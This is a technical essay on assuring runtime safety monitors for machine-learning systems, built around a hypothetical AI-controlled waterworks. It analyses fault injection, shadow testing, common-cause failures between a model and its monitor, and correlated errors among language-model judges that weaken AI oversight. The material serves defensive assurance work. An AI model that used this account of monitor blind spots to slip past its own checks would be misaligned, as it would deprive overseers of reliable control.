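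RoMA estimates very small probabilities by extrapolating. It randomly disturbs one image many times and records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. It then fits a bell curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates how much of the curve lies beyond the point of failure. On a bell curve, a probability of one in a billion corresponds to six standard deviations from the average, but the highest of 1,000 scores is typically about three away. A goodness-of-fit test can't check a part of the curve that contains no scores. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact calculations on small networks, but that is weak evidence for an estimate of one in a billion.

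The certificate would also cover less than a reader might assume from the headline figure. The tools disturb only images that the model already classifies correctly, so errors on ordinary images don't lower the robustness score. The classifier that Levy and colleagues tested got 6.3% of ordinary test images wrong but still scored 99.5% to 99.9% for robustness. Levy and Perl set their limit per hour of operation but compare it with a failure rate per disturbed image. If a camera took ten images a second and every wrong one counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 3 in 100 trillion. Their worked example, a car's emergency brake, includes no measured failure rate. They also exclude drift and unfamiliar inputs, and rely on a runtime monitor, which would itself need to be validated, to detect when conditions leave the certified range.

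The proposal is more useful with a modest target. The authority has to publish the limit before the test, so anyone can repeat the test and see whether the system passes. A water regulator could set a limit of 1% on missed alarms, and 299 demands could be enough to test a system against it. Strigini (2025) similarly said in a talk that a formal argument can show that a claim is outlandish but that a more modest one is provable.

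### Injecting faults

Engineers at the waterworks can create demands by fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and recording whether and how quickly the monitor raises an alarm. In recorded data, they might halve the dose, freeze the turbidity reading or add 0.3 mg/l to the chlorine reading. Software could run 299 such cases in minutes. If each decision took a tenth of a second to compute, running a full year of dosing decisions would take about three hours. Butler and Finelli accept that slow systems are much easier to test in this way, but point out that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

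Tests with injected faults can greatly overstate a monitor's detection rate if those faults differ from the ones that occur in operation. Suppose engineers inject 299 sudden faults and the monitor catches them all. This supports a claim of 99% detection, but only for sudden faults. Suppose also that in operation, sudden faults cause 80% of bad doses and slow drift causes the other 20%. If the monitor catches 99% of the bad doses from sudden faults and 30% of those from drift, its overall detection rate is about 85% (0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 30).

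In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the OOD monitor was perfect under heavy noise but missed most errors under one kind of blur, so a team that injected only heavy noise would have reported a perfect monitor. The faults chosen for a test also tend to favour the monitor, because the engineers who choose them have often designed it to detect those faults.

Ferreira and colleagues therefore want tests to include every threat that a safety analysis identifies. The waterworks could inject 299 faults of each kind and report the results for each kind separately. It should also allow for faults that nobody thought of. If these make up 10% of real failures and the monitor misses them all, it will catch only 89% of failures overall, even if it catches 99% of the faults of the listed kinds. To estimate that share, staff could check what proportion of past incidents would have been missing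 from a list written beforehand.

### Simulating the plant

Injecting faults into recorded data doesn't show what happens after the alarm, because once the fallback takes over, the chlorine level no longer follows the record. A simulation of the plant can calculate the new level, and engineers can run the same flood with and without the monitor to measure how much safety it adds. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which simulation revealed several safety violations that tests of individual predictions had missed.

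But a simulator can only reproduce effects that its developers included. If it assumes that chlorine decays as it did in spring, no number of runs will show how well the monitor handles ammonia from a new factory. Littlewood and Strigini observed in a 2011 article that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and that the main doubts were now about the test software and the oracle, the rule or person that decides whether each result is correct.

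Suppose engineers think there is a 2% chance that an error in the simulator makes its results worthless. Then even a million perfect runs can't by themselves justify more than 98% confidence. Comparing the simulator with the plant for a week would probably be more useful than another million runs.

### Replaying past incidents

Replay feeds the monitor readings from real incidents, with genuine faults and sensor noise. Replay can also show how much earlier an alarm would have come. But most plants have few incidents on record. If the monitor catches all of ten, the zero-failure rule supports a detection rate of only 74%. If engineers used six of the ten to set the monitor's limits, only the other four count as a test, and the figure falls to 47%.

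The records also leave out failures that nobody noticed. Ferreira and colleagues say that companies commonly store large amounts of operating data for people to label later, and suggest that cases flagged by a monitor are useful for future tests. But if the waterworks stored only the flagged cases, the archive would contain no missed alarms, and even a poor monitor would look good when tested on it. The plant should therefore also keep a random sample of ordinary hours and every failure that staff or laboratory tests found independently of the monitor.

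### Running in the shadow of the live system

In shadow running, the monitor receives live data and records its alarms, but neither staff nor equipment acts on them. This measures false alarms well because ordinary decisions are plentiful. At the waterworks, half the monitor's alarms would be genuine if it raised about 1 false alarm per 11,000 good decisions. To show that it has reached that rate, the zero-failure rule requires 33,000 good decisions without a false alarm, which takes about 115 days if the decisions are independent.

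Only about three demands would occur in that time. If the monitor caught all three, the plant could claim a detection rate of just 37%, and the plant might not know about a fourth that the monitor had missed. If the monitor misses one bad decision in a year, randomly checking 1,000 of that year's decisions that raised no alarm would give only a 1% chance of finding it. Staff would find more misses by checking the days when the river was unusual, but the result would no longer be a fair estimate of the rate.

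The results of a shadow run also depend on when it takes place. A run from May to August includes no winter floods, and the false-alarm rate could be much higher in muddy water. The plant needs separate drills to test the response, because nobody has to get to the valve in time during a shadow run.

### When the evidence expires

Test results apply to one version of the monitor, used with particular sensors and often a particular model. When any of these changes, some of the results no longer apply, and how many depends on what the monitor uses.

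| Change at the waterworks | Evidence that expires | Evidence that remains | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the dosing model | The rate of bad doses; tests of monitors that use the model's internal values or training data | Detection rates of the outlet chlorine monitor for each kind of fault | 299 demands of each kind for the affected monitors; a new shadow run |
| Replacing the chlorine analyser | False-alarm rate and detection delay at the outlet | Tests of the dose limits and the valve | Injected faults with the new analyser's noise and lag; a new shadow run |
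| Changing an alarm limit | Detection and false-alarm rates under the old limit | The recorded readings | Replay of stored faults and ordinary hours |
| Adding a second river | Nearly everything that depends on the water | Tests of the valve, timers and switching software | All tests that involve water quality |

Most of the test evidence for the outlet chlorine monitor still applies after the model is retrained, because the monitor measures the water regardless of what made the dose wrong. But the retrained model may fail in different ways. If slow faults become more common, the overall detection rate can fall even if the rate for each kind of fault stays the same.

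Small changes to software can have large effects. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. They also found no convincing measure of how similar two software products are, so engineers have no sound basis for deciding that an old test still counts for 80%, for example. The cautious approach is to discard the results for everything the change could affect, keep the rest, and write down the reason for drawing the boundary there. Levy and Perl require a complete new test after any material update.

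Frequent retraining makes live evidence almost useless for any monitor that depends on the model. If the waterworks retrained its model every quarter, each version would face only two or three real demands before the next one replaced it. The plant would have to rely on created demands, and it couldn't keep reusing the same ones. Engineers who adjust a monitor until it passes the old set of 299 demands have in effect trained it on the test. They can still use that set to check that nothing has become worse, but they need 299 new demands to support the claim.

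An operator can agree with the regulator in advance which tests to repeat after each kind of change. Mirto and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on such plans for medical devices that use AI. The operator would then also know how much testing each retraining will require before deciding how often to retrain.

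## Monitors that share the weaknesses of the model

A monitor can catch most injected faults and still miss many of the monitored model's own failures, because whatever misled the model may mislead the monitor too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause makes two supposedly separate safeguards fail together.

Suppose a poorer version of the dosing model sets one bad dose in 1,000, and its monitor missed 10% of the injected faults. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected bad dose in 10,000 decisions, or about 11 a year at the invented waterworks. But if the monitor misses 60% of the model's real failures, six bad doses in 10,000 decisions go undetected, or about 63 a year. The first estimate would then be too low by a factor of six, even if both measurements were accurate.

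### Four kinds of dependence

A monitor depends most directly on the model when it reads the model's internal values. Suppose the dosing model is a neural network whose internal values stop changing once turbidity passes 10 units. Floodwater at 40 units then produces the same internal values as water at 10. The model doses the floodwater as if its turbidity were 10, and a monitor that reads only those values detects nothing unusual. Something similar probably happened in the runway experiment, where the OMS monitor missed nearly all the errors under heavy noise.

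A monitor may also learn from the model's training data. Guérin and colleagues describe this as usual in recent research, because engineers have no examples of unsafe inputs to train on. Suppose the waterworks' records include three months in which staff underdosed the water without noticing. The model learns to repeat those doses, and the monitor learns that they are normal. Gaps in the shared data do less harm than errors, because a monitor can recognise an input that resembles nothing in the records.

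A shared sensor can mislead both a model and its monitor, even if separate teams wrote their software from separate data. If the turbidity meter sticks at 2 units while the river turns muddy, the model and a monitor on its inputs both receive readings for clear water. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, attribute a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for removing spikes from data on the angle at which the wing meets the air. Other parts of Airbus flight control have separately designed backups, but that software did not.

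The remaining dependence is harder to find than the others because no component connects the two systems, so it would not appear in a wiring diagram or a list of data sources. Suppose the waterworks uses a second language model to review the maintenance agent's plans. A technician writes that pump 2 is "isolated", meaning shut off for work. If both models take this to mean that the pump is on standby, the reviewer will approve an outage of pump 3, and the town will be left with one pump.

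### Why the failure rates don't multiply

The theory of shared failures comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority's output. Eckhardt and Lee in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller in 1989, explained that these programs might fail together because some inputs are harder than others. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* defines an input's difficulty as the probability that a system fails on it.

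Let *θ*<sub>A</sub> be the chance that the model fails on a given input, and *θ*<sub>B</sub> the chance that the monitor would miss a failure there. If nothing else connects the two, the chance of both is *θ*<sub>A</sub> × *θ*<sub>B</sub> for that input. Averaging over all the inputs that occur in operation gives:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

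*E* is the average, and the covariance, Cov, is positive if the inputs that are hard for the model tend to be hard for the monitor too. Multiplying the two failure rates leaves out the covariance. The figures from the waterworks show how large it can be:

| Water | Decisions | Model's failures | Share the monitor misses | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 4 | 0% | 0 |
| Muddy | 1,000 | 6 | 100% | 6 |
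| All | 10,000 | 10 | 10% of test faults, 60% of real failures | 6 |

The engineers had spread their test faults evenly over the year, so a tenth of them fell in muddy water, and the monitor missed exactly those. Multiplying the average fault rate by the average miss rate gives 0.001 × 0.10, or 0.0001. The covariance between the two rates is 0.0005, five times as large.

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose another monitor catches every fault in muddy water but misses 11% of faults in clear water. Its overall miss rate is also 10%, but it would let through only 0.44 failures per 10,000 decisions, less than half as many as an independent monitor would. An operator choosing between two monitors with the same average score should therefore ask where each one fails.

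The formula can be too optimistic for a monitor that reads the model's internal values, because a flaw introduced in training can pass directly into the monitor. The two failures are then connected even for a single input. An operator also can't assume that the covariance is small. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify independence at very high levels of reliability. Measuring the covariance requires observing joint failures, which happen too rarely to observe.

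### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

At lower levels of reliability, researchers can test independence directly. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all the versions on the same million inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 results for an input differed from the reference program's.

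Each version was good on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs if the failures had been independent. They actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight versions failed at once on two of those.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, overlooked one of the two ways this can happen. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved both universities, so having different teachers hadn't prevented them. The programmer with the most experience of real-time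 systems also made several of the common mistakes.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults, and that their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults can't establish independence. One of the critics had also worked on a NASA experiment that rejected independence, using 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's.

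The reply is convincing about independence. It leaves open whether a stricter process would reduce shared failures, because nobody had run a controlled comparison, as Knight and Leveson pointed out.

They had never claimed that extra versions were useless. On average, a single version failed on 0.07% of inputs, while a group of three deciding by majority failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. But if the versions had failed independently at the published rates, a group of three would have failed on only about 0.0001%. A separately written program was therefore a valuable check, but far less valuable than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

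*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

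Changing the programming language made almost no difference to which inputs caused joint failures. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. There were only 429 such inputs in total, so at least 416 of them caused joint failures in all three languages.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a much smaller gain than in 1986. But 68% of the possible groups of three had no failures, so all the failures came from a minority of groups whose programs shared faults. An operator with one model and one monitor can't tell from such an average whether its own pair shares faults.

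Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought that none of the joint failures they found came from flaws in their specification. A shared specification is a risk for any monitor. If the waterworks' engineers underestimate how much chlorine the pipe uses up, a model and a monitor that both rely on that estimate will accept water with too little chlorine.

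### Errors that language models share

Language models often learn from similar text, so one that checks another may repeat its mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another dataset of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

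Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models did too, and this pattern held after controlling for company and architecture. When one model graded the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one.

Plain agreement is a poor measure of shared error, since two good models agree mostly by being right. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that removes this chance agreement:

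$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected by chance. If the two models matched on 91% of questions, *k* would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The paper's version also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

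"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" reports an experiment in which nine models judged the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. These are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

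Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested recent models as judges that choose the better of two responses. They express shared error as the number of independent judges that a group is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ̄* the average correlation between their errors. The table gives their results on 400 pairs of responses. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download, and the ones here were small.

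| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, yet their errors were more correlated than those of the three Gemini models. If each model is wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). The hypothetical monitor at the waterworks also missed about 60% of real failures.

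Choosing weaker judges to get more independence wouldn't necessarily help. By the same calculation, two of the open-weight models would both be wrong on about 16% of cases, compared with 5% for two of the leading models. Mixing the groups gave the most independent evidence, but on these pairs the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone. On a separate set of 300 pairs about safety, the mixed group's majority vote was more accurate, at 71% against 68%.

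Other studies from 2026 also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, compared with less than 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models on forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

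None of these studies involved operational work, so their figures don't apply to a maintenance agent. The studies are still a good reason not to count a second company's model as an independent check until staff have compared the two models' errors on the plant's own cases.

### Testing the remedies

Separate sensors work best when they measure a different physical quantity. Littlewood and Rushby note that nuclear protection systems commonly do this by using temperature, pressure and flow. At the waterworks, the analyser measures chlorine after dosing, so a stuck turbidity meter can't mislead both the model and the monitor. But if engineers fed the analyser's reading to the model, as in the closed-loop version, one faulty analyser could again mislead both. Camera-based systems rarely have this remedy because, according to Dario and colleagues, there is no straightforward alternative to neural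 networks for computer vision.

Separate training data can be hard to obtain, because two sets of records from the same river may both reflect the same staff's habits. Laboratory measurements of how much chlorine the water uses up would be more independent, because they wouldn't include anyone's past dosing decisions.

Monitoring a model with a different kind of method should also help, but the evidence is mixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of AI judge, and found that their errors were still correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include shared training and unstated marking conventions, which the study couldn't separate. The result is only weak evidence against physics-based checks such as a mass balance, which has much less in common with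 a neural network than these judges have with each other.

Engineers can also make the model and monitor less diverse while improving both. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, by Popov and Littlewood, examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If the waterworks tests its model and monitor on the same cases, the faults that remain in both will be ones those cases can't reveal. Using separate test sets reduces this risk.

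A physical limit applies regardless of what caused a wrong dose. If the plant installs a pump that can't deliver more than 2,000 grams of chlorine an hour, no software error can push the dose above 4.0 mg/l at the usual flow of 500 cubic metres an hour. But at half that flow, the same pump could deliver 8.0 mg/l. The pump also can't prevent underdosing, so the plant still needs a limit on the measured chlorine.

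Planted test cases are known bad cases that staff insert into the monitor's live data. For instance, software could show the monitor one recorded bad dose a day without sending it to the pump. If the monitor stopped working, staff would know within a day. But planted cases spread evenly over the year would reproduce the misleading 10% from the example. Knight and Leveson add that people who write test data are likely to overlook what the programmers overlooked.

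The cases should therefore include the model's own past failures that staff found without the monitor's help. Suppose hand samples and laboratory work reveal 20 such failures, and the monitor misses 12 of them. The estimated miss rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Even 36% is far above 10%. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate shared mistakes, and Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each model-judge pair against ground truth.

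### A second channel that may be perfect

All of these remedies reduce the covariance, but none of them shows that it is zero. Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which engineers can still multiply probabilities. It arose from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that could each shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and so much simpler that engineers might plausibly claim it had no design faults.

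Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. If B is perfect, that never happens.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
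3. The system then fails only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect for its whole life, whatever the demand. If *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are known, A's failure on a hard input therefore says nothing about which it is.

The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \leq p_A \times p_B$$

Suppose channel A is the poorer dosing model, which fails once in 1,000 decisions, and channel B is the fixed rule that closes the valve if chlorine stays too low. If engineers are 99% confident that the rule is perfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01, or one failure in 100,000 decisions. Showing that a monitor catches 99% of failures is very different, because such a monitor is certainly imperfect and the 1% it misses may be concentrated on the inputs that defeat the model.

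For the same reason, this argument doesn't show that learned monitors improve reliability. Engineers already know that these monitors miss some errors, so *p*<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the bound is just the model's failure rate. The monitors may still be useful, but the operator has to measure their benefit on real failures. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the reasoning to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", but learned monitors fall far short of that standard too.

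The assumptions are hard to meet even for a simple rule. Perfection means the channel never fails to prevent the hazard, so proving that the code matches its specification isn't enough. The rule at the waterworks requires 0.8 mg/l at the analyser because engineers allowed for a loss of 0.2 mg/l in the pipe. If the pipe uses up 0.4 mg/l, code that matches the specification will still accept unsafe water. A single failure in testing also disproves the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say engineers must then replace the whole channel.

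Nobody can measure *p*<sub>B</sub> as they would a failure rate, so it rests on the assessors' judgement of proofs, reviews and tests. Their doubts about the two channels may also be linked. If they see A fail in testing, for example, they may wonder whether the developers of both channels misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one extra term, *C*, and assume that if the shared fault exists, the system always fails:

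$$P(\text{system fails}) \leq C + p_A \times p_B$$

They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for *C*. The bound for the waterworks would then double to two in 100,000, and even complete confidence in the rule could lower it only to one in 100,000.

Littlewood and Rushby's model leaves out hardware failures, which matter at the waterworks because the rule depends on an analyser. If the analyser read too high 0.5% of the time, independently of the AI model's errors, that would add 0.001 × 0.005, or 0.5 in 100,000. The bound also covers only failures to act. Littlewood and Rushby analyse the risk of a valve closing without cause separately.

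### Where the monitoring can stop

If a monitor can fail, something should watch it, and the same applies to whatever watches it. Adding more learned monitors is a poor solution. Suppose a second monitor learned from the same records as the first and so misses 90% of the failures the first missed. Undetected failures would fall only from 6 to 5.4 in 10,000, and the plant would have another source of false alarms.

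The chain can reasonably stop at a component simple enough for engineers to examine completely. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues describe simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors, and Simplex relies on it too. For the maintenance agent, that component would be the rule that keeps two pumps available, with no language model above it. Staff can check the rule's record of which pumps are running by looking at the pumps.

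An assessor can state how much doubt will remain. According to Littlewood and Rushby, British assessors commonly reject a claimed failure probability below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, however good the evidence. They interpret these limits as a judgement that doubts about the requirements and shared hazards never disappear entirely.

At the waterworks, the chain would run from the dosing model to a learned monitor, then to the fixed chlorine limit, and then to the hand sample that checks the analyser every five days. The hand sample can be wrong if the testing kit is out of date or the person taking it is careless. But it shares no software, training data or sensor with the model, and another person can repeat it in a few minutes.

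## The assurance evidence that operators and regulators ask for

The engineers at the hypothetical waterworks may be satisfied that their chain of checks can end with a hand sample. But a regulator who visits a year later sees only test results, drawings and alarm records, and needs to know how they bear on whether the system is safe. An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear and offshore operators in Britain have had to write them for decades.

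### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case has a claim, evidence for it, an argument connecting the two, and assumptions under which the argument holds. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete assurance case for SMIRK, an emergency brake for cars that runs only in a driving simulator. Such openness is unusual, and their industry partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability.

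SMIRK's radar detects objects in front of the car. If a collision is less than 4 seconds away, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. When it finds one, an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few fixed rules check that the result is physically possible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If both checks pass, the car brakes.

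| Part | SMIRK | Invented waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car brakes if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian | Water that reaches the first customer holds enough chlorine to disinfect it and no more than 4.0 mg/l |
| Argument | The network finds pedestrians, and the OOD monitor rejects other objects | The model usually sets a safe dose, and when it doesn't, the monitor detects this and the valve closes in time |
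| Evidence | Tests on 208,884 images and in 76 simulated scenarios | Injected faults, a shadow run and valve drills |
| Assumptions | Clear daylight, a rural road, at most one pedestrian, no other traffic, at most 70 km/h | At least 5 °C, pH no higher than 7, at least 90 minutes to the first customer |

SMIRK's claim contains the words "if, and only if", so the system must both brake for pedestrians and avoid braking unnecessarily. Failing to brake can kill a pedestrian, although the driver can still brake. Braking hard for a traffic cone, which the researchers call ghost braking, can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to prevent it. The network addresses the danger to pedestrians and the OOD monitor addresses ghost braking, so the safety case depends on the monitor as much as on the network.

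Borg and colleagues built a safety case for a car using AMLAS, a process from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. Its six stages cover the scope of the case, the requirements, the data, the training, the independent tests and the deployment. They produce 34 items of evidence, including a log of the system's known errors. The process required this much evidence even though the car never encounters rain, darkness or more than one pedestrian. A waterworks would need evidence that covers a river in every season.

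### What the monitor did to SMIRK's case

SMIRK's out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unusual input. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter. The researchers switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

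Engineers who had not worked on the network then tested it on figures and shapes that it had never seen.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a pedestrian correctly marked, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
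| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network made too many false detections on its own. Adding the monitor brought them well below the limit, and the rest were pedestrians whom the network had marked imprecisely, so braking would have been right. But the monitor also discarded 2,762 correct detections to remove 307 false ones, or about nine correct detections for each false one.

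The losses were also uneven. The test images showed three figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. By the published counts, the construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 lost detections, or 92%. The network recognised him almost every time, but the monitor classified him as unlike the people in the training data, even though the operating envelope explicitly included road workers. A regulator who saw only the average miss rate of 3.2% would not have known this.

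It is also unclear whether SMIRK met its own requirements, though Borg and colleagues concluded that it met them all. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, SMIRK misses a pedestrian at most once. The results use a looser limit of 97%. With the monitor switched on, the figure was 97.7%, which meets the looser limit but not the written one.

This may matter less than it seems. In the full simulation, the car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 standard pedestrian scenarios, four of which involved the construction worker. It still hit the pedestrian in two, both of which began with the pedestrian within 20 metres. But even a random sample of 25 scenarios would be too small to support a claim above about 89%. The case is most useful as a model of openness, because outsiders can find a discrepancy like the one between 99% and 97% only if both numbers are published.

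### Testing the case while the system runs

A safety case can look thorough and still be wrong about something basic. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who compiled it had missed serious fire hazards, and he blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

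One remedy is to argue against the case on purpose. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) cites work by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, who use this kind of debate to decide what to monitor. At the waterworks, a critic might ask what would happen if the pipe used up more than the 0.2 mg/l of chlorine that engineers allowed for. Nobody could answer that from the original tests, so the plant would need to measure chlorine at the first customer's tap as well as at the tank outlet.

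*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes how to link monitors to the assurance argument. An assumption monitor watches for conditions the designers ruled out, and a confidence monitor keeps a numerical score for each claim. If the river cooled to 4 °C, an ordinary envelope monitor would switch to the fallback. An assumption monitor would also mark the disinfection claim as unsupported, and staff could see which other claims relied on it.

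The score can come from counting failures. In the version by Denney and colleagues that *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* describes, engineers start with an estimate from the approval tests and revise it as the system runs. A simple form of the calculation is:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k_0 + k}{n_0 + n}$$

Here *k* is the number of bad doses among *n* decisions since approval, and *k*₀ and *n*₀ express the earlier evidence as equivalent counts. Suppose the approval tests count as one bad dose in 10,000 decisions, and staff then find 11 bad doses in 30,000 decisions, or about 15 weeks. The estimate rises to 12 in 40,000, or 3 in 10,000. If the monitor misses 10% of bad doses, the estimated rate of undetected bad doses rises from 1 to 3 in 100,000. If the safety case allows only 2 in 100,000, the claim no longer holds, and the operator has to restrict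 the model or repeat the approval.

The updated estimate depends heavily on the weight given to the earlier evidence. If the engineers had treated the approval tests as worth 100 bad doses in a million decisions, the same 11 failures would raise the estimate only from 1 to 1.08 in 10,000. An overconfident operator could maintain a failing claim for years this way, so a regulator should ask how the operator chose *n*₀.

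The score can also be falsely reassuring if staff learn of failures only from the monitor. If it missed 60% of the 11 bad doses, staff would count only four or five, and the estimate would rise to at most 1.5 in 10,000 instead of 3. The count therefore has to include failures that staff find by other means, such as hand samples.

Most monitors don't produce the numbers that such a calculation needs. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that they typically report only whether a condition holds, not how likely a failure is. They also usually ignore how often each set of conditions occurs. It may also be uncertain which conditions apply at a given moment. For example, staff might disagree about whether slightly cloudy water counts as muddy, and the estimated failure rate could depend on the answer.

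Operators tend to have alarms in one system and approval documents in another. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations put AI principles into practice in running systems. The studies rarely connected runtime signals to evidence of compliance, and many described designs or prototypes that nobody had evaluated in realistic operation. The reviewers also had difficulty deciding which studies to include. Their initial agreement on the full texts scored only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

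One technique from that review would suit a waterworks. Engineers write requirements as rules that software can check, and the software blocks the installation of any new model that fails them. The plant could use this to block any retrained dosing model without results from new fault tests. Software can check that the results exist and meet the limits, but an engineer still has to judge whether the tests included the right faults.

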